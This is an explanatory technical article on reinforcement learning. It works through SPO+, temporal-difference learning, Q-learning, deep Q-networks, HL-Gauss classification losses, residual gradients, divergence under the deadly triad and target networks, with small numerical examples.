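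Training a predictor to improve choices directly, instead of to reduce prediction error, helps most when the predictor is too simple to fit the truth everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with two roads whose costs follow curves as a measured quantity x changes, but the predictor is limited to a straight line for each road. Lines fitted by squared error follow the data closely but cross at the wrong value of x, so the predictor picks the wrong road over a range of x. Other lines fit the data very poorly but lead to the correct choice for all 20 data points, because they cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, where the better road changes.

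The decision loss changes only in jumps, the same drawback as training on reward directly. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replaced it with a smoother upper bound, SPO+. For a choice between Right and Left in the small task, their formula reduces to

max(0, 2.6 − 2 × (forecast for Right − forecast for Left))

If the forecasts put Left ahead by 1, this loss is 4.6, while choosing Left reduces the reward by 2.6. The loss falls steadily as the forecast for Right rises relative to the forecast for Left, and reaches zero once Right leads by 1.3, half the true gap. After that, training no longer changes the forecasts.

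"Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" tested SPO+ on simulated routes through a 5 × 5 grid, using linear predictors. When the true costs were linear or nearly so, SPO+ and squared error did about equally well, with squared error slightly better on noisy data. As the true costs became more strongly curved, SPO+ generally did better, but with the largest training set, random forests, which are more flexible predictors trained for accuracy, did about as well.

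Other researchers have found a similar trade-off. *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation* (2022) reviews work in which models trained on decisions gave significantly better solutions than models trained for accuracy, even though they often predicted less accurately. In the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), Mo Liu concludes that better predictions do not in general lead to better decisions. Liu also argues that collecting data wherever predictions are most uncertain, a standard strategy in statistics, doesn't directly suit decision-focused training.

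Yet Elmachtoub and Grigas note that basing decisions on the mean, which squared error targets, also minimises the expected decision loss, as long as the mean leaves no tie for the best decision. Their method has an advantage when the model can't represent the mean. The earlier results therefore don't show that squared error is the wrong loss for a predictor that can fit the truth.

The decision loss is also hard to calculate in reinforcement learning, because it depends on how good the best alternative would have been. A route planner can look up past travel times on roads it didn't use, but a system that goes Left doesn't observe the reward it would have received for going Right. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) trains on decisions as they happen and reports better results than prediction-focused training in simulations, but it assumes that the full cost function becomes known after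 each round.

The other obstacle is that the system uses its forecasts again in the targets for earlier states. Suppose training at M was designed only to get the choice there right, and it produced forecasts of 1 for Go and 0 for Stop. The system would choose correctly at M, but the target for Right would be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. That is less than the 1 for Left, so the system would go Left at S and lose 2.6. The forecasts at M therefore have to be about the right size, even though the system only needs their order to choose correctly at M.

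### Exploration

Greedy choice gives the predictor no data on the actions it avoids. Suppose all estimates in the small task start at 0 and the system breaks ties in favour of Left. It goes Left, receives 1 and raises its estimate for Left, so it goes Left every time after that. Its estimate for Left becomes perfect, but its estimate for Right stays at 0, although the true value is 3.6.

Occasional random actions solve this problem in a one-step task, but they may not be enough in a long one. If a reward requires the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps, a system that chooses at random finds it about once in a million episodes.

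Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, proved that the difficulty can remain even when prediction is easy. They studied tasks in which the system sees complex observations, such as images, that each come from one of a small number of hidden states. Assuming that a certain code-breaking problem is hard, they constructed tasks in which exploring all the states takes far more computation than solving the matching regression problem. They also showed that no efficient algorithm can find a good policy for every task of this type, even with a tool that solves the regression problem instantly. However, they built these tasks to be difficult, and they identified several natural special cases in which regression is enough.

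### Too many actions

Finding the action with the highest estimate can be impractical even when actions are discrete. SquareCB makes a separate prediction for each action in every round, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of actions. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million possible actions.

Choosing an action whose estimated value is close to the highest is often good enough. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) shows that if the chosen action's estimated value is always within η (eta) of the highest, the upper bound on the loss grows by η/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, a search that misses the highest value by up to 0.1 therefore adds at most 1 to the bound. Finding an action that close to the maximum can still be difficult when the predictor is a neural network whose estimates have many peaks.

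### Getting accurate values in the first place

All these guarantees assume an accurate predictor, and Singh and Yee stressed that theirs doesn't show how to obtain one. When they wrote, few theoretical results guaranteed that training a function such as a neural network would produce a small ε, and researchers reported informally that achieving this could be hard.

Their bound also requires small errors for every action in every state, while regression reduces the average error on the data it receives. Farahmand proved a weaker version for average errors. When ζ is 1, this version shrinks with the 4/3 power of the root-mean-square error, while their bound shrinks with the square of the largest error. Neither version gives a guarantee if some policy can reach states that an optimal policy never visits, because the factor C is then infinite.

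We usually can't check how large ε is, because that requires knowing the optimal values. The Bellman error is easier to estimate and puts an upper limit on ε. If the Bellman error for the optimality equation is at most δ in every state, the state values are off by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.1 allows value errors of up to 10. The bound on the lost return is then 1,980, which isn't useful if the largest possible return is 100.

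## How does temporal-difference learning turn rewards into training targets?

The most direct way to learn values is ordinary regression on returns. The system records the return G that followed each state in an episode and uses it as the target for that state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The step size α (alpha) sets how far each update moves the forecast towards the target. With α = 0.5, a forecast of 0 rises to 1.8 if the return was 3.6. The Monte Carlo method uses the return as the target. This is supervised learning in the usual sense, with the state as the input and the return as the correct answer. But the system has to wait for the episode to end before updating, and returns can vary a lot.

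Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces most of the return with a later forecast, so the system can learn after every step.

### Learning from changes in the forecast

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained temporal-difference (TD) learning with the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method waits until Saturday and compares every forecast with the actual weather. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast comes in higher.

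The two approaches are closely related, because the final error of a forecast is the sum of all the later changes. Suppose the forecast drops to 60% by Friday and then it rains, which counts as 100%. Monday's forecast was 50 points too low, and the later changes of +25, −15 and +40 also add up to 50. For forecasts P₁ to Pₘ and an outcome z,

z − Pₜ = (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) + (Pₜ₊₂ − Pₜ₊₁) + … + (z − Pₘ)

The correction to Monday's forecast can therefore build up in instalments. With a step size of 0.1, instalments of +2.5, −1.5 and +4 add up to the same 5-point rise as a single correction on Saturday. Sutton used this to prove that his TD(1) procedure makes exactly the same weight changes over a whole sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule, a classic supervised method for linear predictors. TD(1) doesn't have to store every earlier forecast until the outcome arrives, and for sequences of up to M steps it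 often needs only 1/M of the memory and computing speed that the Widrow-Hoff rule needs.

TD(1) applies each change equally to all the earlier forecasts. In the more general TD(λ), a change moves the forecast from k steps earlier by only λᵏ (lambda to the power k) as much. When λ is 0, each change affects only the forecast just before it. For a table with one entry per state, TD(0) is

Pₜ ← Pₜ + α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ)

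Temporal-difference learning uses the supervised update, but trains each forecast except the last toward the next forecast instead of the outcome. The last forecast in a sequence is still trained toward the outcome. Building targets from the predictor's own later estimates is called bootstrapping.

### When a forecast is a better target than the outcome

A forecast can be a better training target than the actual outcome, even though the forecast may be wrong. Sutton illustrated this with a board game in which long experience has shown that a certain bad position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there to the bad one, and wins anyway. Regression on outcomes uses the win as the new position's target, so it rates that position as winning. TD(0) uses the bad position's estimated value as the target, so it rates the new position as having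 a 10% chance of winning. TD(0)'s estimate is better because the player was lucky after reaching the bad position.

Sutton also described a case where TD(0) passes back the wrong value. Suppose the bad position usually leads to defeat, but always leads to victory if the player arrived from the new position. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the bad position is then not a complete state, because the future also depends on how the player got there.

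Sutton tested the methods on a random walk along seven positions, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, for an outcome of 0, or G, for an outcome of 1. The correct forecast for a position is the probability of ending at G, which rises in equal steps from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven values of λ, from 0 to 1.

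In his first experiment, he trained each procedure repeatedly on the same ten walks until its forecasts stopped changing. The average error was largest for λ = 1, the Widrow-Hoff rule, and smallest for λ = 0. The corrected chart in an *Erratum* plots the errors on a scale from 0.19 to 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01 for each point.

This result is surprising because the Widrow-Hoff rule minimises the error on the training data, but the forecasts that best fit past outcomes aren't always the best forecasts of future ones. Suppose the player reached the bad position in ten games and won one of them, and the new position came up only in the game that was won. A forecast of 1 for the new position fits these games perfectly. TD(0), trained repeatedly on the same games, settles on 0.1, because the new position led to the bad one, which led to a win one time in ten. Sutton proved that,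 for tables and for linear predictors with linearly independent inputs, TD(0) trained this way with a small enough step size settles on the forecasts that would be correct if the frequencies in the data were the true probabilities.

In the second experiment, each procedure went through the ten walks only once, and all forecasts started at 0.5. The Widrow-Hoff rule again did worst, but the best λ was about 0.3. One reason λ = 0 did not do best is that TD(0) passes information back slowly. If the first walk goes from D to E to F and then ends at G, TD(0) changes only the forecast for F. The forecast for E can change only on a later walk, and the forecast for D later still.

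### Adding rewards to the target

In these examples only the final outcome matters, but in reinforcement learning a reward can arrive at every step. Sutton extended the method to totals that build up over time, such as the delay in sending a packet through a network. With discounting, the target for state s becomes the reward r plus the discounted forecast for the next state s′. The target minus the current forecast is the TD error, δ (delta):

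δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The target is a single sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The system can therefore learn without being given the probabilities in that equation, and a small step size averages out the random variation between samples.

The target's only information from outside the predictor is the reward and the fact that the end of an episode has value 0. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which Sutton calls the earliest known use of a TD method, shows why this matters. It moved its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next, but never set the last evaluation to the result of the game. A useless predictor that gives every position the same value would satisfy that rule perfectly. Samuel added a fixed term for the difference in pieces to discourage this, but the adjustable terms could still cancel it out.

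For action values, there are two common updates, which differ only in the next value they use:

- SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]
- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. In its update, a′ is the action the system takes next. Q-learning instead uses the next action with the highest estimate, even if the system takes a different one.

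Suppose the predictor in the small task rates Go at 4 and Stop at 0. The system goes Right and then tries Stop. The SARSA target for Right is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the Q-learning target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If the system instead tosses a coin at M to choose between Go and Stop, the SARSA targets average 1.8, which is the value of Right under that policy. SARSA is called on-policy because it learns the value of what the system does, including its exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy, since it learns the value of choosing greedily even while the system does something else.

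### Three episodes of Q-learning

Suppose the system already correctly estimates the value of Left as 1, and all its other estimates are 0. The step size is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. To explore, the system takes the actions Right and then Go in each of three episodes. It updates its estimates right after each step, so it updates the estimate at S before the one at M.

| Episode | Target for Right | Squared TD error at S | New Q(S, Right) | Target for Go | Squared TD error at M | New Q(M, Go) |
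|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.24 | 1.8 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

In the first episode, the system updates Right before it has received the reward of 4. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the estimates at S don't change. The reward then raises the estimate for Go to 2. In the second episode, the target for Right is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and its estimate moves halfway there, to 0.9. The estimate for Left is 1, so Left is still the greedy choice. The third episode raises the estimate for Right to 1.8, which makes Right the greedy choice, although 1.8 is half of its true value under the best policy.

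The TD error at S was zero in the first episode, when the estimate for Right was furthest from the truth, because the estimate and the target were both 3.6 too low. The squared error rose to 3.24 in the second episode, as the estimate began to improve, and was the same in the third, even though the estimate was closer to the truth by then. At M, the target is a true reward, so the squared error falls steadily from its initial value of 16, which the best action in the task produces.

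Updating M before S would raise the estimate for Right to 0.9 after one episode and 1.8 after two, so the greedy choice would switch one episode earlier. Sutton noted that working backwards can carry an outcome to the start of a sequence in a single pass, but the system has to wait for the sequence to end. Regression on full returns would be faster still, raising the estimate to 1.8 after the first episode. But this small task has no randomness, so the full return contains no random variation for TD learning to filter out.

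### Looking several steps ahead

A target can also include several real rewards before it turns to a forecast. The n-step target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where r₁ to rₙ are the next n rewards and sₙ is the state that follows them. With n = 1, this is the TD(0) target. If n reaches the end of the episode, it is the full return.

A larger n gives less weight to the forecast, and so to any error in it, but adds random variation from more rewards. The table shows this trade-off for a never-ending task with γ = 0.9, in which every forecast is 1 too high and the rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1.

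| Steps of real reward | Average error of target (bias) | Variance of target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4.62 |
| All | 0 | 5.26 |

Collecting more data can average out the variance, but it doesn't remove the bias unless the forecasts improve. One-step targets therefore work well when the forecasts are already accurate, and targets that use more steps help when the forecasts are poor.

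The λ target avoids choosing a single n by averaging the targets of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step. It equals the current forecast plus the TD errors that follow, each discounted by γλ for every step of delay:

V(sₜ) + δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

In the first episode of the small task, the TD errors were 0 at S and 4 at M. With λ = 0.5, the target for Right would have been 0 + 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, halfway between the one-step target of 0 and the full return of 3.6.

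*Start Classifying* (2026) describes how PPO, the actor-critic method for language models, uses the same sum of TD errors to estimate advantages. The paper trains models on problems with a single reward at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and finds that λ = 1 works best for its policy updates. When γ is also 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel and the target is the final reward, so a critic learns by regression on outcomes, without bootstrapping.

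Longer targets suit Q-learning less well because the real rewards in them depend on the actions the system took. If it goes Right and then tries Stop, the two-step target for Right is 0, even if the predictor already predicts a value of 4 for Go.

### One training step of a deep Q-network

Sutton's proofs cover linear predictors. In a neural network, changing the forecast for one state also changes the forecasts for others, and training can become unstable. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless trained a network by Q-learning to play seven video games from the screen image, and outperformed all earlier approaches on six. A 2015 version added a frozen copy of the network for calculating targets. One training step, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*,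 works as follows:

1. The network receives the last four screen images and outputs one estimate for each available action. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one. The chance of a random action falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
2. The system stores the images, the action, the reward and the next images in a memory that holds the most recent million frames.
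3. It draws 32 stored transitions at random.
4. For each one, it calculates the target as the reward plus 0.99 times the frozen copy's highest estimate for the next images. If the game ended there, the target is only the reward.
5. It adjusts the current network to reduce the squared difference between the target and the estimate for the stored action, treating the target as a fixed number.
6. After a set number of updates, it replaces the frozen copy with the current network.

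For example, if the reward is 1 and the frozen copy's highest estimate is 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. A current estimate of 5.5 is 0.45 too low, so the squared error is about 0.2. The reward affects the network's parameters only through the target in step 4.

Storing transitions lets the system learn from each one many times, and drawing them at random makes the 32 examples less alike than consecutive frames would be. The memory also contains data from many past versions of the policy. Without this older data, a network that started to prefer moving left would soon train mostly on situations from the left side of the screen.

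The frozen copy helps prevent a feedback loop. Without it, an update that raises the estimate for one screen often also raises the estimates for the very similar next screen, and so raises the target. The estimate and the target could then keep raising each other. Computing the target with older parameters delays this effect and makes runaway growth much less likely. When Mnih and colleagues disabled either the memory or the frozen copy, performance got worse.

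"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" trained a separate deep Q-network on each of 49 games, with the same settings and about 38 days' worth of play for each game. The networks outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29.

Two further adjustments made training more stable but changed what the network predicted. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so large and small gains in score counted the same. They also limited the error used in each update to between −1 and 1, which makes large errors count as they would under absolute error. The forecast is then no longer always the mean. For a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, the limited updates balance when 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 × f, which gives a forecast f of about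 0.43 instead of the mean, 3. A system with that forecast would choose a sure payment of 2 over the gamble.

### Classification in place of regression

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, kept the TD target but changed the loss. They divided the range of possible values into bins and had the network output a probability for each bin. The forecast is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. Training turns each target into a set of probabilities as well, and reduces the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers:

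loss = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the target's probability for bin i and pᵢ is the network's. The table shows three of the ways to convert a target into probabilities, using a target of 1.8 and bins centred on whole numbers.

| Method | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| HL-Gauss | 4.0% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 1.8 |

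One-hot picks the nearest bin and loses the exact value, which causes errors that can build up through bootstrapping. Two-hot keeps the value by splitting the probability between the two neighbouring bins. HL-Gauss spreads it over more bins according to a bell curve centred on the target. (The table uses a standard deviation of 0.75 bins, the paper's usual setting.)

The predictor still learns to forecast an average, because cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the average of the target probabilities. For the gamble, with bins at 0 and 10, those probabilities are 70% on 0 and 30% on 10. The forecast is then 3, the same as with squared error.

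Distributional reinforcement learning methods instead learn the probabilities of different returns. HL-Gauss encodes only a single expected value as a set of probabilities, as *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out, so the width of its bell curve does not indicate how risky an action is.

On 60 Atari games, a deep Q-network trained with HL-Gauss substantially outperformed one trained with squared error. It also outperformed C51, a well-known distributional method, which suggests that the loss accounts for much of C51's success. Two-hot did worse than squared error. In a simulated robot task, replacing squared error with HL-Gauss raised peak performance by 67%. The advantage of HL-Gauss tended to grow with network size. When Farebrother and colleagues trained networks on variants of the game Asteroids, larger networks did much worse than smaller ones with squared error,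 but slightly better with HL-Gauss.

Farebrother and colleagues then tested why classification helped. Having the network output probabilities but still training on squared error brought no gain, so the cross-entropy loss was essential. Most of the advantage over squared error also disappeared when they trained on a fixed dataset with SARSA targets, which estimate the value of the policy that collected the data. With Q-learning targets, the best next action can keep changing during training, and classification seems to handle such shifting targets better. It may also handle noise better. When random rewards were added to a fixed dataset, performance fell more slowly under HL-Gauss than under squared error. Removing the randomness from the Atari games made the two losses perform about equally, according to the paper's text, although a figure caption gives the opposite result.

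### Classification critics in 2025 and 2026

*Start Classifying* applies HL-Gauss to PPO critics for language models and leaves the policy update unchanged. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of competition mathematics problems. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem.

| Critic's training | Correct attempts (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
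|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two classes, success and failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| One-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

Classification alone doesn't explain the gain in correct attempts, because one-hot and the two-class critic did slightly worse than squared error on that measure. The gain from HL-Gauss varied from 0.9 to 5.2 percentage points between problem sets, and two-hot beat HL-Gauss on one set.

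The paper accepts that squared error has the right optimum, here the probability of eventually getting the answer right. But it argues that in practice a critic trained on squared error ends up further from that optimum and is too optimistic about partial answers that will probably fail. Suppose a partial answer has a 10% chance of success but the critic forecasts 30%. Training then reinforces a rare success too little, because its estimated advantage is 0.7 instead of 0.9, and penalises each failure too much, because its estimated advantage is −0.3 instead of −0.1. HL-Gauss critics gave better-calibrated forecasts on the same partial answers.

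Classification requires someone to choose the range of the bins in advance, which is difficult when values differ enormously in size. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) describes this problem in a method that solves optimisation problems by repeatedly splitting them into smaller ones. The method's values span several orders of magnitude, so equal bins wide enough to cover the largest would lump the small ones together. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) presents a method that learns the range during training. It matched HL-Gauss on most continuous-control tasks and improved on it in some. The paper also proves that the method's loss is an upper bound on the mean squared Bellman error, so reducing the loss limits how far the forecasts can be from satisfying the Bellman equation.

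## How does this differ from ordinary supervised learning?

An ordinary supervised learner, such as a program that estimates house prices, trains on fixed examples with fixed answers. If a house sold for $300,000, that figure remains the target even as the program's estimates change. Each update follows the slope of the same loss function, so with small enough steps the average loss falls until it levels off.

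Like supervised learning, TD learning moves a prediction towards a target, but its targets include the predictor's own forecasts, its data depend on the policy, and its updates follow only part of the loss gradient.

### Moving targets and changing data

In the previous section's three Q-learning episodes, the task stayed the same, and the target for Right rose from 0 to 2.7 only because the forecast for Go had improved.

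The data can shift too, because a Q-learning system's estimates determine which actions it takes and therefore what it records. A house-price program doesn't influence which houses are in its training set. Once the estimate for Right passes 1, the Q-learning system mostly stops going Left and starts collecting data at M. New data change the estimates, which can change the policy again, and in some known examples the policy never settles.

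If the policy stays fixed, the mix of data can stay fixed too. But the targets still change, and the updates still differ from those of supervised learning.

### Half of a gradient

The current forecast V(s) and the next forecast V(s′) come from the same parameters, w. Changing w to reduce the TD error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) therefore moves both the forecast and its target. Gradient descent on ½δ² takes both effects into account:

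w ← w + αδ[∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

Here ∇V(s) lists how much V(s) changes when each parameter rises slightly. TD learning leaves out the last term and treats the target as a fixed number:

w ← w + αδ∇V(s)

Researchers call this a semi-gradient update. In program code, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the system computes the target with gradient tracking switched off.

In general, the shorter update isn't the gradient of any other loss. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Barnard (1993) with showing this, and the small task gives a simple example. When gradient descent follows a fixed smooth function, raising one parameter by 1 changes the slope for a second exactly as much as raising the second by 1 changes the slope for the first. In the small task, raising the forecast for Go by 1 raises the TD error for Right by 0.9, but raising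 the forecast for Right by 1 has no effect on the update for Go, whose target is the reward of 4. Therefore, no fixed smooth function has slopes that match these updates.

TD learning can still come close to gradient descent. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) shows that, for linear predictors trained on the policy's own data, the average update makes as much progress towards the solution as half a gradient step on a certain quadratic function. The update may also add sideways movement to this half step, but not if the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it goes from any state to any other as often as it goes back. The small task isn't reversible, because the system moves from S to M but never from M to S.

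One can also view TD learning as a series of regression problems. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes each update as one gradient step on a squared error whose target is computed with a frozen copy of the current parameters. The next update uses a new copy, so the loss function changes.

### Differentiating through the target

In 1995, Leemon Baird proposed the residual-gradient method, which keeps the missing term. It follows the full slope of the squared error, so it adjusts the next forecast as well as the current one.

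After the first episode of Q-learning, the forecast was 0 for Right and 2 for Go. If the system goes Right again from these forecasts, the TD error is 1.8. With a step size of 0.5, both methods raise the forecast for Right to 0.9. The residual-gradient method also lowers the forecast for Go by 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.81.

| Method | New forecast for Right | New forecast for Go | Squared TD error if the step is repeated |
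|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 0.9 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Residual gradient | 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.03 |
| True best values | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |

The residual-gradient method reduces the loss much further, but partly by moving the forecast for Go away from its true value of 4. The forecast for Go already reflected a real reward, while the forecast for Right was still at its arbitrary starting value. TD learning passes information only from later states to earlier ones, whereas the residual-gradient method also moves later forecasts towards earlier ones, even when the earlier ones are not yet based on any reward.

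The damage is temporary here. When the system takes Go and receives 4, its forecast for Go rises to about 2.6, compared with 3 under TD learning. Both methods eventually reach the true values, because the small task has no randomness and only the true values make every TD error zero.

The full gradient is more stable. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), residual-gradient methods converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with a neural network and data from another policy. Most semi-gradient methods lack this guarantee. Baird also proposed a compromise that mixes the two updates.

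### Two samples of the same step

In a random environment, the residual-gradient method can converge to the wrong values even when it stores values in a table and has unlimited data. Suppose Right leads to M half the time and to a new state N the other half. The system always collects 4 from M and 0 from N. With γ = 1, the true values are 4 for M, 0 for N and 2 for Right.

The forecasts that minimise the squared TD error are 3 for M and 1 for N.

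| Forecasts for Right, M and N | Average squared error on Right | Average squared error on the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 0 (true values) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 3 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the true values, the target for Right is 4 or 0, so the forecast of 2 is always off by 2. Moving the forecasts for M and N closer together reduces that error by more than it increases the errors at M and N.

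The average squared TD error has two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The first part is the squared Bellman error, which is zero at the true values. The second is variance due to chance. Supervised learning has a similar term, such as the 21 in the earlier gamble, but it is harmless there because no parameter affects it. Here the variance depends on the forecasts for M and N, so following the full gradient reduces it by making those forecasts less accurate.

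To follow the gradient of the squared Bellman error instead, the system has to multiply the average TD error by the average slope. Using the same random next state for both gives the average of the product, which is usually different. The system can fix this by sampling the next state twice from the same starting point, once for the error and once for the slope. A simulator can return to S and go Right again, but a robot that has fallen over can't return to the moment before its fall. Researchers call this need for a second sample the double-sampling problem. TD learning avoids it because its update doesn't contain the slope of the next forecast.

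### When TD learning converges

When the values are stored in a table, TD learning and Q-learning both converge to the true values if the system keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For Q-learning, the true values are those of the best policy.

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) gives the main result for linear predictors, which multiply each feature of a state by a weight and add the results. In a system that follows one fixed policy forever and updates its forecasts along the way, TD(λ) converges with probability 1 if the features are linearly independent, the step sizes shrink suitably and the process meets some technical conditions.

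The proof first shows that replacing every forecast with the expected reward plus the discounted next forecast brings the forecasts closer to the true values. It then shows that fitting the linear predictor to these new targets can't undo that progress, as long as both steps measure distance with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. With other weights, the fitting step can increase the error by more than the discounting reduces it.

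Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy. If some setting of the weights gives the true values, TD(λ) finds it. Otherwise its root-mean-square error can exceed that of the best linear predictor, by a factor of at most

(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this factor is 10 for λ = 0, 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 1. The bound is lower for longer targets, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that learning was often faster in experiments with λ below 1.

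Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem doesn't cover neural networks or a system whose policy never settles as it learns. They constructed a nonlinear predictor for a three-state task in which every reward is 0, so the true values are also 0. As the predictor's single parameter changes, its three forecasts trace an outward spiral. The TD targets lie closer to zero than the current forecasts, but they are also rotated around the spiral's centre, and the nearest point on the spiral lies further out. The forecasts therefore grow without limit, even on the policy's own data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could diverge in the same way.

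### A divergence example

A linear predictor can also diverge if it trains on the wrong mix of data. Suppose state X always leads to state Y, Y ends the episode, and every reward is 0. The predictor has a single parameter, w, and forecasts w for X and 2w for Y. Setting w to 0 gives the true values exactly.

Suppose w starts at 10, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The forecast for X is 10 and the forecast for Y is 20, so the target at X is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The TD error is 8, and the update raises w to 10.8. This also raises the forecast for Y to 21.6, which makes the next target 19.44 and the next error 8.64, so the update has increased the error it was meant to reduce. Each further update at X multiplies w by 1.08, so w is about 21.6 after ten updates and about 22,000 after a hundred. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

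Updates at Y have the opposite effect. The target there is 0 and the forecast is 2w, so each update lowers w by 40%. A system that learns from its own complete episodes makes one update at Y for every update at X. Each episode then multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, and after ten episodes w is about 0.13. The forecasts still converge with six updates at X for every update at Y, but they diverge with seven.

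Such an imbalance can arise when a different policy collected the data. Suppose other actions were available at Y, and that policy nearly always took one of them. The data would then contain many steps from X to Y but very few examples of what the policy being evaluated does next.

The divergence requires three ingredients:

- **Function approximation:** With a table, updates at X would leave the forecast for Y at 20. The forecast for X would settle at 18, which is wrong but stable.
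- **Bootstrapping:** If the target for X were the actual return of 0, each update would lower w by 10%.
- **Off-policy data:** Complete episodes from the policy being evaluated would include enough updates at Y to bring w down.

Researchers call this combination the deadly triad, and *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) uses it to explain why Q-learning is unstable with neural networks. The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. The deep Q-network has all three elements, yet it learned to play dozens of Atari games.

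The residual-gradient method is stable in this example. Its update at X also accounts for how changing w changes the target. The update multiplies w by 0.936, so w falls from 10 to 9.36.

### What target networks repair

In the example with X and Y, a target network (the frozen copy in a deep Q-network) would hold the target for X at 18 until the next copy. After ten updates at X, w would be about 15.2, compared with 21.6 without the frozen copy. If the system waits long enough before copying, w settles at 18. The next copy then raises the target to 0.9 × 36 = 32.4 and w starts rising again, so freezing the target slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

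*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reaches the same conclusion more generally. If the system fits its predictor fully to each set of frozen targets before copying, the target network smooths training but doesn't change its end result. With linear predictors and off-policy data, the forecasts may still fail to converge. For inferring rewards from recorded behaviour, the lecture note recommends minimising the Bellman error directly instead of bootstrapping, with a correction for the double-sampling bias.

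Target networks work better in practice than this result might suggest. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes strong experimental support for them, whether the system copies the whole network periodically or moves the copy slightly after each update. But it also says the usual theory of linear Q-learning doesn't fully explain why they help.

Learning depends on how often the copies are made. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* tested frozen targets in tabular Q-learning. When the intervals between copies were short, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium intervals it was fast but then stopped improving, and with long intervals it was slow but succeeded.

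A frozen copy is also out of date by design. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce the problems this delay causes by giving priority to updates on which the current network and the older copy agree. Another approach, which *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) attributes to Vincent and colleagues (2025), shares every layer except the last between the two networks. This saves memory and keeps the two networks similar.

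### What gradient-TD methods repair

Gradient-TD methods use true gradient descent to minimise a different objective, the projected Bellman error. A linear predictor usually can't match all its targets at once, so some Bellman error remains whatever its weights are. The projected Bellman error measures only the part that the predictor could remove by changing its weights. With a linear predictor, it is zero exactly where TD learning would settle if it converged, so gradient descent leads to the same solution.

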